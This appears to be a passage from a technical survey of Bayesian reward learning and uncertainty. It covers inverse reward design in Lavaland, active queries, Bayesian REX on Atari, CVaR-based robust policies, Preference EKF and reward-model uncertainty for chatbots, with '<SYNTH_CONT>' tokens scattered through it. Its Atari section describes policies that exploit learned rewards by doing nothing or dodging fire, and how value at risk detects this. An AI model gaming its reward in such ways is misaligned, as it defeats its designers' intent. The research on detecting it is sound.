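Using the training features worked best. The researchers attribute this to the test maps being so similar to the training maps that a familiar kind of route usually existed. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. Hadfield-Menell concluded on AXRP that the inference cannot supply the fallback. If a designer wants the robot to act differently when it is uncertain, "you have to say what to do in that case".

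### The Lavaland experiments

The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a grid on which a simulated robot moves up, down, left or right. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell, and compared a robot using IRD with one that maximised the written reward literally.

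In two simple versions, the robot had features that indicated the type of terrain. One version tested whether it avoided lava that the designer had left out. In the other, the robot had two sensors, and lava registered as grass on one and as a target on the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the IRD robot entered lava less often than the literal one in both versions. When the sensor readings conflicted, it headed for a target that registered as one on both sensors.

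These versions are unrealistic because they include a feature for a terrain nobody anticipated. In two harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a normal distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted rewards of 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist.

In one of the harder versions, the researchers produced the written reward by fitting a linear function of the 50 numbers to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. The results were similar to those of the simple versions. Many sets of 50 weights lead to the same behaviour on dirt, grass and targets but give lava very different rewards, and all of them stay plausible. The robot could therefore detect that its estimate for lava was unreliable, even without a feature for lava.

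In the other, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the written reward depended only on the label. Both robots did worse here. The classifier had no label for lava, so it had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava cell on a map as a target, which attracted the literal robot. The IRD robot's inference problem was harder because it had to explain its training behaviour with a linear function of the 50 numbers, and that behaviour depended on a nonlinear classifier. It had to find a linear function that fitted reasonably well and also estimate how uncertain that function was. Many practical systems rely on learned classifiers in this way, so this weaker result may be the more relevant one.

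The measure also leaves something out. It counts only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list several other limits. The robot solves planning problems as part of its inference, which is slow in complex environments. The model of the designer is simple and does not allow for systematic mistakes. No people took part in the study. The rewards are linear, and the prior must give some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the robot received only the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weighted sum of the three would represent what Alice wants.

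### What one good reward hides

The researchers expected that the most important use of the posterior would be to ask the designer further questions. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, developed a way to choose those questions. Their example is an assistant that books flights. Alice wants a cheap flight, but she would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. The following flights fit the example:

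| Price | Layover | Overnight | Total cost to Alice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $6 | Yes | Yes | $14 |
| $7 | No | Yes | $10 |
| $8 | Yes | No | $13 |

Alice starts with a reward based only on price, and the assistant picks the $6 flight. She adds a penalty of 5 for a layover, and it picks the $7 flight. That is the best of the three, so she stops revising the reward. She has forgotten about overnight flights, and neither of the assistant's choices reminded her of them. Later the assistant has to choose between two nonstop flights, one overnight for $6 and one in the daytime for $8. It books the overnight flight, although Alice would gladly have paid the extra $2.

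IRD alone does not solve this problem. With these three flights, any overnight penalty below $6 makes the $7 flight best, so Alice's reward function gives almost no evidence of which penalty she has in mind.

Active inverse reward design asks Alice to choose between two reward functions by comparing the flights they lead to. Neither function accounts for layovers. One counts only the price and leads to the $6 flight. The other adds a penalty of 3 for flying overnight and leads to the $8 flight. Neither flight is the best available, but Alice prefers the $8 one, which costs her $13 in total instead of $14. Both flights have a layover, so her answer shows that she would pay more than $2 to avoid flying overnight.

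Someone who always picks the best reward function from a list of ten can give only ten different answers. Comparing the ten in pairs can reveal their full ranking, which is one of about 3.6 million possible orders. Small queries also make Z(w) easy to compute, because Alice can choose only from the options in the query.

### Gains from asking the designer

The system chooses the query with the highest information gain about the true reward. Checking every possible set of reward functions would take too long, so it builds the query by adding one function at a time. Mindermann and colleagues also tried feature queries, in which the designer sets one or a few weights while the system fixes the rest at informative values. A designer could set a weight by moving a slider and watching the behaviour change.

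The researchers tested the method on a flight-booking task with 100 flights and 20 features, and on a grid where an agent had to approach hot objects and avoid cold ones. In each experiment, a simulated designer answered 20 queries about one training environment. They then measured regret in 100 new environments.

Even randomly chosen small queries did better than the original IRD after as few as five answers. Larger sets of reward functions did better on the first query, because choosing among many options quickly reveals the best behaviour in training. Small queries became more useful once the system had mostly found that behaviour and needed to learn about the alternatives.

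Choosing queries by information gain did substantially better than choosing them at random. The advantage grew over time, because a random query is unlikely to address the little uncertainty that remains near the end. Building queries one function at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random queries.

The system could also infer a true reward with hundreds of feature interactions, even though the designer saw only linear reward functions. This works because the inference uses the behaviour that a reward function produces, whatever its form. When the researchers wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, the posterior still narrowed but regret stayed high, as with the linear model in mini-golf.

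All these answers came from the same model of human choice that the system used for its inference, so they don't show how well real designers would answer the questions. The agent also planned with the posterior mean, so it was not cautious. The questions can't reveal the weight of a feature missing from the training environment, so they would have helped Alice with overnight flights, which were present in that environment, but not with lava.

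### Showing the designer more environments

A system needs evidence from more environments to learn about missing features. A designer who writes one reward function for several environments often fixes the behaviour in one and breaks it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets designers write a separate reward function for each environment. The system then multiplies one IRD likelihood per environment to obtain a single posterior.

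In this work, thirty participants used sliders to set rewards for a grid world, and sixty set them for a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Writing a separate reward function for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing one for all of them, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. In the grid world, applying IRD to the single reward function also lowered its regret, though separate functions still did better. Participants were shown the desired behaviour and only had to reproduce it, which is easier than deciding what they wanted.

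In further tests, separate reward functions helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. The advantage disappeared when every environment contained all five, because the designer had to weigh all the features against each other each time. Ratner and colleagues also found less regret when only a few reward functions produced the right behaviour in an environment. Such environments tend to be harder for the designer, but a reward function that works in one rules out more alternatives.

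In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) had the system choose the environments. It proposed the one in which a new reward function from the designer would reveal the most about the true reward. Their task was a simulated car merging into the left lane among other vehicles and obstacles. The system often proposed scenes in which the current reward function failed, although nobody had programmed it to look for failures. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. A designer who tested only the scenes that looked most difficult would have missed this failure.

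Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution tried the method. The reward functions they wrote for the proposed scenes led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than those they wrote for random or difficult-looking scenes. Some proposed scenes revealed behaviour that broke none of the rules the researchers had set, such as a car narrowly avoiding a collision. If a scene reveals a missing feature, the designer can add it, and the system recomputes the posterior using all earlier reward functions.

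The system can propose only scenes that its simulator can produce, so a simulator without lava would not have helped Alice. He and Dragan warn that a car may still fail unexpectedly if the real world differs drastically from the simulator.

Someone must also decide which quantities the reward function may depend on. Shi and Knox start with that decision in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026). They guide a person from a task description to a list of basic objectives, then to measurable outcomes. An algorithm then selects some of these outcomes as reward terms, using a graph of how they cause one another. Finally, comparisons narrow the range of possible weights. The reward is still linear, but the earlier steps give the person a systematic opportunity to notice what is missing.

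### What caution costs

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unexpected giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava.

On AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked why a robot should be risk-averse when decision theory recommends maximising expected utility. Hadfield-Menell replied that risk aversion is a practical substitute for knowledge that the prior leaves out. The experiments used a normal prior, under which an unfamiliar terrain is as likely to be very good as very bad. In reality, the worst surprises may be much larger than the best ones. A designer could put this into the prior, but would have to specify what kinds of disaster are possible and how likely they are. Filan pointed out that the prior would need a heavy tail only on the bad side, because the good and bad extremes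 would still balance if both became more probable. On this view, caution is justified when surprises tend to be harmful, but otherwise makes the robot miss opportunities.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* measured the trade-off by combining active queries with cautious planning. The method handles environments in groups and carries the posterior from one group to the next, so the robot can learn about features that appear only later. The system needed about 40 simulated answers to reach its best performance when new features kept appearing, and at most 30 when all the features were present from the start.

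Of the cautious planners the study compared, the one that subtracted the variance of the reward from its mean worked better than those that subtracted 100 times the variance or took the worst of 10 or 100 sampled rewards. But even this planner gave up a lot of reward while the posterior was wide. It took very safe routes and often missed others that were safe enough and much more rewarding, a problem known as blindness to success. The loss disappeared only when the robot was almost certain of the true reward, and by then a robot that used the mean did equally well. If the penalty for variance is large enough, a robot could even choose an action it knows to be harmful over a good one whose reward is uncertain.

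## Bayesian neural reward models in Atari games and robot control

Researchers chose two features, speed and angle, to describe each of the mini-golf robot's shots. In an Atari video game, the input is a stack of four 84-by-84-pixel images, and nobody can easily write down which combinations of pixels matter. A neural network can learn useful features from the images, but it has far too many weights for the methods described so far.

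A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over some or all of its weights. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian REX (Reward Extrapolation), which keeps a posterior over a small part of the network.

### Why the full posterior is out of reach

Bayes' rule gives the relative probability of any two settings of a network's weights. To turn these ratios into probabilities, a system would have to sum over every possible setting. Even if each weight could take only two values, the number of possible settings for a network with a million weights would have more than 300,000 digits.

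Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids that sum. It starts from one setting, proposes a small random change, and accepts or rejects the change using only the ratio of the two posterior probabilities. In a long enough run, it visits each region roughly in proportion to the region's posterior probability, so the settings it visits serve as samples.

Sampling is slow because each proposal needs a new likelihood, which depends on the reward at every step of every recorded game. With 12 games of 1,000 steps each, 100,000 proposals would take 1.2 billion passes through the network. Ramachandran and Amir's original method is even slower because it has to find the best policy for each proposed reward function. Brown and colleagues estimate that a single sample in an Atari game would take more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor.

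### Sampling only the last layer

Bayesian REX learns from comparisons between recorded games, so it never has to find a best policy while it samples. It also samples only the weights of the network's last layer:

1. Train a network that turns each game screen s into 64 features, φ(s).
2. Freeze the network. The reward of a screen is now w·φ(s), and only the 64 weights in w are unknown.
3. Run each recorded game through the network once and store the sum of its features, Φ. The total reward of the game is w·Φ.
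4. Start from a random w of length 1. Propose a new one by adding a little normal noise and rescaling the result to length 1.
5. Use the stored sums to compute the Bradley–Terry probability of all the comparisons, and multiply it by the prior. If the result is higher than before, accept the proposal. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of new to old.
6. Record the current w and return to step 4.

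Storing the sums avoids most of the computing time. With 12 games, each proposal takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications, however large the frozen network is. A laptop without a graphics processor drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes, using the 66 comparisons that 12 games allow.

Sixty-six comparisons are very few for training a deep network, so its features might capture only what happens to separate those 12 games. The researchers therefore also trained the network to reconstruct the screen, predict the features of later screens, infer which action the player took, and estimate the time between two screens. When the network was trained on these extra tasks without the comparisons, policies trained on the resulting rewards scored 0 in the racing game Enduro.

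The recordings came from partly trained agents. The researchers ranked the recordings by their true scores, which they hid from the learner. In all five Atari games tested, policies trained on rewards from the posterior beat the best recording. In Breakout, the best recording scored 32 and these policies averaged about 390. An earlier method that learned a single reward function from the same recordings reached 221 in Breakout, but did better than Bayesian REX in two of the other games.

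### Detecting a policy that exploits the reward

The samples also give a distribution of returns for any policy. The researchers let the policy play 100 games, average its feature sums, and multiply that average by each sampled w. If the posterior is right, the policy's return should exceed the 5th percentile of the results with 95% probability. In finance, this percentile is called the value at risk.

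Better players survive longer, so a learned reward function may give a small positive reward for every step, whatever the player does. To test this, the researchers wrote a policy that does nothing. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, it survives until the software stops the game after 99,994 steps. The table compares this policy with a player partly trained on the true score. For Breakout, the table also includes a policy trained on the reward function at the posterior's peak.

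| Game | Policy | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | Actual score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | Partly trained player | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout | Partly trained player | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout | Trained on the learned reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |
| Seaquest | Partly trained player | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
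| Seaquest | Does nothing | 2,472 | 843 | 0 |

In all three games, the policy that does nothing has a higher mean predicted return than the partly trained player. In Beam Rider, its predicted reward averages only about 0.001 per step, against 0.019 for the player, but its episodes last 34 times as long. Some of the sampled reward functions assign doing nothing a slightly positive reward and others a slightly negative one. These differences add up over nearly 100,000 steps, so the 5th percentile of its predicted return falls far below zero.

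A low percentile can also be a false alarm, as it was in Breakout. The policy trained on the learned reward is by far the best player, yet it has the lowest 5th percentile. Brown and colleagues think this is because the recorded games never reached the upper rows of bricks, which left open the possibility that a player should hit only the lower ones. They then ranked one game by this policy above the original 12, ranked one game of doing nothing below them, and sampled again. The good policy's 5th percentile rose to 289, and the do-nothing policy's fell to −13.5.

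The method failed in Seaquest, where doing nothing had a 5th percentile of 843, far above the real player's 25.3. Almost all of the sampled reward functions overvalued doing nothing, so they varied too little for a low percentile to reveal the error. Adding one ranked recording of doing nothing lowered the figure to −578, but the researchers already knew which exploit to include.

Training can also lead to exploits that nobody planned. An early version of Bayesian REX produced a Beam Rider policy that stayed alive by shuffling left and right between the enemies' lines of fire. The researchers compared this policy with two others over the first 2,000 steps. It scored 2.2, and its cautious estimate, the 5th percentile, was 10.2. This was lower than the 19.5 for a policy trained on the true score, which earned 2,135. But the policy trained on the final version's learned reward had a 5th percentile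 of 38.1 and earned only 649. Optimising against the learned reward had apparently inflated the cautious estimate along with the mean, much as the optimiser's curse inflates the highest of many estimates.

Brown and colleagues also tried two common alternatives. In all five games, an ensemble of five networks gave a player that did nothing a lower 5th-percentile return than any partly trained player, but in three games it also ranked the best of the partly trained players below the worst. Dropout, which repeats predictions with randomly chosen weights switched off, rated the player that did nothing far above the partly trained players in Breakout and Seaquest.

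### Conditional value at risk

A 5th percentile doesn't show how bad the worst 5% of cases are. In Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, a robot can cross a patch of ground whose effect on its reward is uncertain:

| Reward for crossing | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

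The average is 5, so a robot that maximises the average crosses. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. For the worst 5% it is −500, and for the worst 10% it is the average of −500 and −40, which is −270. The corresponding values at risk are −40 and 0. If the disaster were ten times as bad, at −5,000, neither value at risk would change, but the two CVaRs would fall to −5,000 and −2,520.

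CVaR also accounts for how likely a disaster is, which worst-case planning ignores. If the chance of −500 fell to one in a million and the rest of its probability moved to −40, the worst case would still be −500, but the CVaR for the worst 5% would rise to about −40.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine CVaR with the mean. Their method, BROIL, looks for the policy with the highest value of

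λ × (mean return) + (1 − λ) × (CVaR of the return).

Both terms use the posterior over reward functions. A λ of 1 gives the policy that is best for the posterior mean, and a λ of 0 gives the policy that is best for the bad cases alone. Suppose the robot can avoid the patch with a detour that has a reward of −100. If the bad cases are the worst 5%, the robot crosses the patch only if 5λ − 500(1 − λ) > −100, which requires a λ above 0.79.

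Finding the policy with the best value at risk is intractable in general. CVaR is easier because it can be written as a maximum:

CVaR = max over σ of (σ − E[max(0, σ − return)] / q),

where q is the share of worst cases. In the example, with q = 0.1, the maximum is at σ = 0 and gives −(0.05 × 500 + 0.05 × 40) / 0.1 = −270. With a finite number of states and known rules for moving between them, this turns the whole problem into a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve efficiently. A laptop took about two minutes for a grid with 3,600 states.

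In one test, a factory must decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. Doing nothing is cheaper on average, but has a growing chance of a very large cost. The factory never replaces anything when λ is 1, while at 0 it always replaces parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. At intermediate values, it gives up a small amount of expected return for a large improvement in the worst 1% of cases.

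The result also depends on the reference point, as it did in Lavaland. In a second test, a demonstrator crosses white squares and avoids red ones, but the demonstration doesn't show what to do from one corner of the map. When BROIL measures total return with λ at 0, it takes a shortcut through a red square, because white squares may carry a penalty too and the shortcut crosses fewer of them. When it measures return relative to the demonstrator's, it avoids red squares entirely.

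Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety. A policy that is robust to every reward function in the posterior can still fail in a way that none of them penalises.

### Robust policies in continuous control

Javed and colleagues extended BROIL to tasks with continuous movement, where a linear program no longer works. Their version trains the policy through repeated updates. Before each update, it scores the policy's recent behaviour under every sampled reward function and gives extra weight to the functions under which the policy does worst. This scoring takes more computation but no additional experience in the environment.

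They tested it with posteriors from Bayesian REX. In one task, a simulated robot had to pick up rubbish and stay out of a grey border area, with only three comparisons to learn from. The posterior mean gave about as much reward for being on the white floor as for picking up rubbish, so a policy trained on the mean had little incentive to pick any up. It collected 1.6 pieces per run, while the robust policy collected 8.4 and spent less time in the grey area. Many of the sampled reward functions penalised the white floor, so a policy could not do well under all of them by standing still.

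In another task, a robot arm had to reach a target. No demonstration had entered one region of the table, so, as with lava, the feedback contained no information about it. The sampled weights for the region ranged from −1 to +1, and their mean happened to be positive. A policy trained on the mean spent 13.5 steps per run there, compared with 1.7 for the robust policy, which also spent slightly more time at the target.

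Caution therefore did not reduce reward in these tasks, whereas the cautious planners in the previous section gave up a lot of it. This may be partly because so little feedback left the posterior mean easy to exploit. The comparison also favours the robust method, because in the rubbish task the researchers reported the best λ they had tried, and a developer without access to the true reward could not choose it that way. Training sometimes became unstable when λ was close to 0. In a navigation task, a λ of 0 gave a lower mean and CVaR than a λ of 0.2.

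### Updating the weights after every answer

Bayesian REX processes a fixed set of comparisons. A system that chooses its own questions needs a new posterior after each answer, and restarting MCMC every time is slow. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) introduces a faster method called Preference EKF, which estimates the network's weights with an extended Kalman filter. Engineers use this filter to track quantities such as a vehicle's position from noisy measurements, and Preference EKF treats each answer as a measurement of the weights.

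The filter stores a normal distribution over the weights, including the covariance of every pair. For 5,000 weights, that is a table of 25 million numbers. Preference EKF therefore lets the weights move only along a limited set of directions:

weights = θ* + Az.

Here θ* is a fixed starting point, z is a list of 200 numbers, and A converts those numbers into changes to all the weights. The covariance matrix of z has only 40,000 entries. To choose the directions that A uses, Zhou and Biyik briefly train the network on eight labelled comparisons, save its weights 200 times as it trains, and extract the main directions in which the weights moved. Random directions also work and need no initial data.

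The update is easiest to follow with a single direction, so that z is one number with mean μ and variance Σ. The system first predicts the probability p that the person will prefer option A. It then computes H, the rate at which p changes as z changes. With y equal to 1 if the person chooses A and 0 otherwise, the update is

K = ΣH / (H²Σ + V)

new mean = μ + K(y − p)

new variance = Σ − KHΣ.

V is the assumed noise in the answers, which Zhou and Biyik set to 0.07. K, the gain, determines how strongly the system responds to a surprising answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, H equals p(1 − p) multiplied by the effect of z on the reward gap. The following table assumes that this effect is 1 and that Σ starts at 1.

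| Predicted chance of A | Answer | Change in mean | New variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | A | +0.94 | 0.53 |
| 95% | A | +0.03 | 0.97 |
| 95% | B | −0.62 | 0.97 |

An expected answer changes almost nothing, while an answer to an open question nearly halves the variance. The system discards each answer after using it. In practice it repeats the calculation five times per answer, because H depends on the current estimate of z. It also adds a little variance before each update so that it keeps learning.

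To choose a question, the system draws 100 values of z, converts each into a complete network, and computes the information gain from the networks' predictions, using the same formula as for the mini-golf robot.

### How Preference EKF compares with other methods

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour from simulated walking robots, a robot hand and agents in mazes. Each method started with eight comparisons and was then allowed 60 queries. Simulated people answered the queries, and about 5% to 15% of their answers were wrong. Zhou and Biyik compared the method with an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation for the whole network, and MCMC on the last layer, which is close to Bayesian REX.

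Over the 60 questions, Preference EKF predicted held-out answers better than the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation, and about as well as last-layer MCMC. Some of its advantage was present before the first question, perhaps because the other methods overfitted the eight initial comparisons.

The methods differed most in speed. Preference EKF took 12 minutes, compared with 355 for the Laplace approximation and 780 for last-layer MCMC, and was about five times as fast as the ensemble. The other methods went back over all the earlier answers after each new one. The ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation failed to learn when the researchers cut their work to match Preference EKF's, but last-layer MCMC still did well.

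Preference EKF did slightly better when it chose questions by information gain than when it asked random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The ensemble improved substantially when its questions were chosen by information gain. The results therefore support Preference EKF more strongly as a fast way to maintain a posterior than as a way to ask better questions.

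A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. On one walking task, Preference EKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods and came second to the ensemble on the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Those figures come from only three runs, but plots covering all 12 tasks also showed Preference EKF, along with last-layer MCMC, as the best calibrated.

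For three image-based tasks from a related collection, V-D4RL, the researchers trained an image network on 150 comparisons, froze it, and ran the filter only on the small network above it. Preference EKF matched the ensemble on these tasks, and dropout did worse. The researchers left out the other two methods because of how much computation they required.

With real people's answers, no method predicted well, and choosing the questions didn't improve any method's predictions. Zhou and Biyik suggest this is because the answers came from many people with different preferences, while their method is designed for one person.

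They also trained policies on the mean reward from each method's posterior. These policies performed about equally well, even though the reward models clearly differed in how well they predicted answers. As in mini-golf, accuracy on comparisons was a poor predictor of how well a policy behaved. The experiment used the posterior only to choose questions and compute the mean reward, so it did not test cautious behaviour.

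### What frozen features and subspaces cannot express

With frozen features, the variance of the reward gap between two situations is dᵀCd, where d is the difference in their features and C is the covariance of the last-layer weights. This variance is 0 if the features are identical. If a household robot's network learned from recordings without people, driving past a person and driving into one could have the same features, and no percentile or CVaR would reveal the risk.

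The mini-golf robot's designers could read its list of two features and notice what was missing, but this is hard to do with 64 learned features. A Gaussian process on known features also becomes uncertain far from its data, whereas a frozen network may turn an unfamiliar screen into ordinary-looking features and score it confidently. Brown and colleagues state that their bounds hold only if the features are good, the sampler has explored the posterior properly and the comparisons are accurate. They leave detecting a missing feature to future work.

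Preference EKF can adjust features in every layer, but only in the combinations that its 200 directions allow. Any change outside those directions has zero variance. If the true reward requires such a change, more answers will make the model confidently wrong, like the linear reward in mini-golf. Zhou and Biyik warn that the restriction could lead a system to neglect the preferences of minorities.

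The filter's normal distribution also has a single peak. If the evidence suggests that a person likes either very fast or very slow driving, the distribution may settle on one of the two or centre on a medium speed that the person dislikes. MCMC can represent both possibilities, at least in the last layer, if it runs long enough to find them. Zhou and Biyik leave open whether their method would work for reward models as large as those behind chatbots.

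## How well language reward models estimate their own uncertainty

A reward model for a chatbot usually starts from a language model with billions of weights. The language model turns a question and an answer into an embedding, a list of numbers, typically a thousand or more, and a small final part called the head turns the embedding into a reward. Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate the uncertainty of that reward, but most studies used one method without comparing it with others. In February 2026, *RewardUQ*, from ETH Zurich, compared four of these methods.

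Each method gives every answer a reward r and an uncertainty u. The researchers turn these into a range from r − βu to r + βu, where β sets the width.

### The four methods

One method trains an ensemble of 20 small heads on the embeddings of a frozen language model. Each head is a neural network with two layers of 128 units and its own random starting weights. The reward is the average of the 20 scores, and the uncertainty is their standard deviation. An optional penalty discourages each head from moving far from its starting weights. With this penalty, training on comparisons makes the heads agree where there are data, but elsewhere they disagree because each keeps more of its random start. The method takes little compute because the language model processes each answer only once.

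Another method builds the ensemble from low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter leaves a weight matrix frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, an adapter of rank 16 has 32,000 numbers to train instead of a million. *RewardUQ* used eight sets of adapters of this rank, each with its own linear head. Because the adapters change the inner layers, each member can learn its own embedding, but the language model has to process each answer eight times.

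The dropout method has no separate reward model. It relies on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons by turning around the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty:

reward = τ × ln(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)) + a constant for each question.

If training makes an answer 1,000 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, the answer's implied reward rises by 6.9τ. Dropout switches off a random share of the embedding, here between 1% and 10%. Developers normally use it only during training, but here it stays on afterward. The system computes the implied reward 20 times with different parts switched off, then takes the average and standard deviation. More comparisons reduce the standard deviation only if they lead to weights that are less sensitive to dropout.

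The Bayesian linear head is close to the last-layer methods used for robots and Atari games. The reward is θ·z, where z is the embedding and θ is a list of weights with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1/λ. A Laplace approximation then gives

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = λI + Σ w ddᵀ.

The sum runs over the comparisons, and d is the difference between the embeddings of the two answers. The factor w equals p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the recorded choice, so comparisons with p near 0.5 count most. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) adds this calculation to an already trained head with about 512 weights.

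The factor w depends on θ, so a system that keeps collecting comparisons would have to recompute the whole sum each time θ changes. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) leaves w out to save computation, and *RewardUQ* does the same.

### The linear head in numbers

Suppose the embedding's two features are the number of genuine sources an answer cites and the number of invented ones. People judge 100 pairs of answers that differ only by one genuine source. With λ = 1 and no factor w, H has 101 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The last column of the table shows what happens if the frozen language model merges the two features into one, the total number of sources.

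| Answer cites | Uncertainty, separate features | Uncertainty, merged feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One genuine source | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One invented source | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.20 |

When genuine and invented sources have separate features, the head is highly uncertain about invented ones because no comparison covered them. If the two share a feature, the head loses that uncertainty and gives invented sources the full reward it learned for genuine ones.

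Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, studied this problem in image classifiers that combine a neural network with a Gaussian process. They trained the classifiers on photographs of animals and vehicles, then showed them images of house numbers. One classifier labelled 94% of animal and vehicle images correctly, but its uncertainty distinguished them from house numbers no better than chance. Another classifier, with a different network constrained to keep different inputs apart, gave the house number the higher uncertainty in about 96% of pairs containing one image of each kind.

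A linear head can also become too certain without any merging. Suppose people judge another 100 pairs that differ by one invented source. The uncertainty for an answer with one source of each kind falls to 0.14, although nobody has judged such an answer. If an invented source does more damage when it appears beside a genuine one, the head can't represent that effect, so its uncertainty estimate leaves out the possibility.

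Leaving out w lowers the head's estimated uncertainty further. If the head gives the recorded choice a 73% chance in each of the first 100 comparisons, the uncertainty for a genuine source is 0.22 with the full formula and 0.10 without w. If the chance were 95%, the full formula would give 0.42. A larger β can correct an error that is the same for every answer, but the error from leaving out w varies with how close the comparisons were.

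### Why rewards must be centred

Comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, and for a language model the zero point can differ from question to question. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pointed out that this can make disagreement within an ensemble meaningless. In the following example, three heads score two answers to the same question.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Gap | A after centring | B after centring |
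| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Head 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Head 3 | −3 | −4 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three heads score A higher than B by 1, yet before centring the ensemble's uncertainty is 4 for each answer. The arbitrary offsets between heads would also distort the minimum or median of the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of (r(A) + r(B))² to the training loss, which pulls the average reward of each pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* uses this term for both ensembles and describes it as crucial but often overlooked. Reward models trained on ratings of single answers don't need it, because the ratings fix the zero point.

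The linear head has a related problem. If two answers share a feature, such as the topic of the question, the feature cancels out of d, so comparing them doesn't reduce the uncertainty about its weight. In the example with 100 comparisons, suppose two answers each cite one invented source, and one of them also cites a genuine source. Each answer's reward has an uncertainty of about 1, but the gap between the rewards has an uncertainty of only 0.1. *RewardUQ* compares the ranges of the individual answers, and with the β of 0.5 that it uses for the linear head, the ranges overlap unless the rewards differ by more than 1. The method therefore treats some rankings as doubtful even though the posterior gives them a high probability. This is cautious, since the uncertainty of a gap is never larger than the sum of the two separate uncertainties.

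### Measuring calibration and confident mistakes

The expected calibration error compares predicted probabilities with what people chose. It sorts the predictions into groups of similar probability, finds the difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each group, and averages the differences, weighted by group size. Suppose 600 predictions average 70% and are right 64% of the time, while 400 average 90% and are right 80% of the time. The error is 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.076.

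*RewardUQ* adds a similar measure for the ranges. It computes the highest and lowest probability that the ranges of the two answers allow, then measures how far the observed frequencies fall outside these bounds. Uninformative predictions can score perfectly on both measures. A model that gives every pair a 50% chance has a calibration error of zero, because the test includes each pair in both orders. Similarly, no observed frequency can fall outside bounds of 0% and 100%.

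The researchers therefore also check whether a model is confident in the right places. They count a prediction as confident if the ranges of the two answers don't overlap. The confident false rate is the share of all pairs for which the model is confident and ranks the answers wrongly, and the confident true rate is the share for which it is confident and right. They combine the two in a ranking score:

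score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T).

T and F are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, CT is the number of confident right predictions, and CF is the number of confident wrong ones. The table shows the formula's results for three hypothetical models that each rank 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly.

| Model | Right and confident | Wrong and confident | Ranking score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
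| Cautious | 500 | 50 | 0.46 |
| Bolder | 700 | 120 | 0.50 |
| Always confident | 800 | 200 | 0.40 |

The score penalises a model that is always confident, but it ranks the bolder model above the cautious one, which makes fewer than half as many confident mistakes. A developer worried about a policy exploiting such mistakes might reasonably choose the cautious model. The researchers acknowledge that the score involves such trade-offs. The score also depends on β, which was 2 for the small heads and for dropout but 0.5 for the linear head.

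### What the comparison found

The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 AI-labelled comparisons, and kept only settings with low calibration errors on 1,000 held-out comparisons. They then tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark that covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. To see whether the results depended on the training data, they repeated the training on two other datasets, with about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons.

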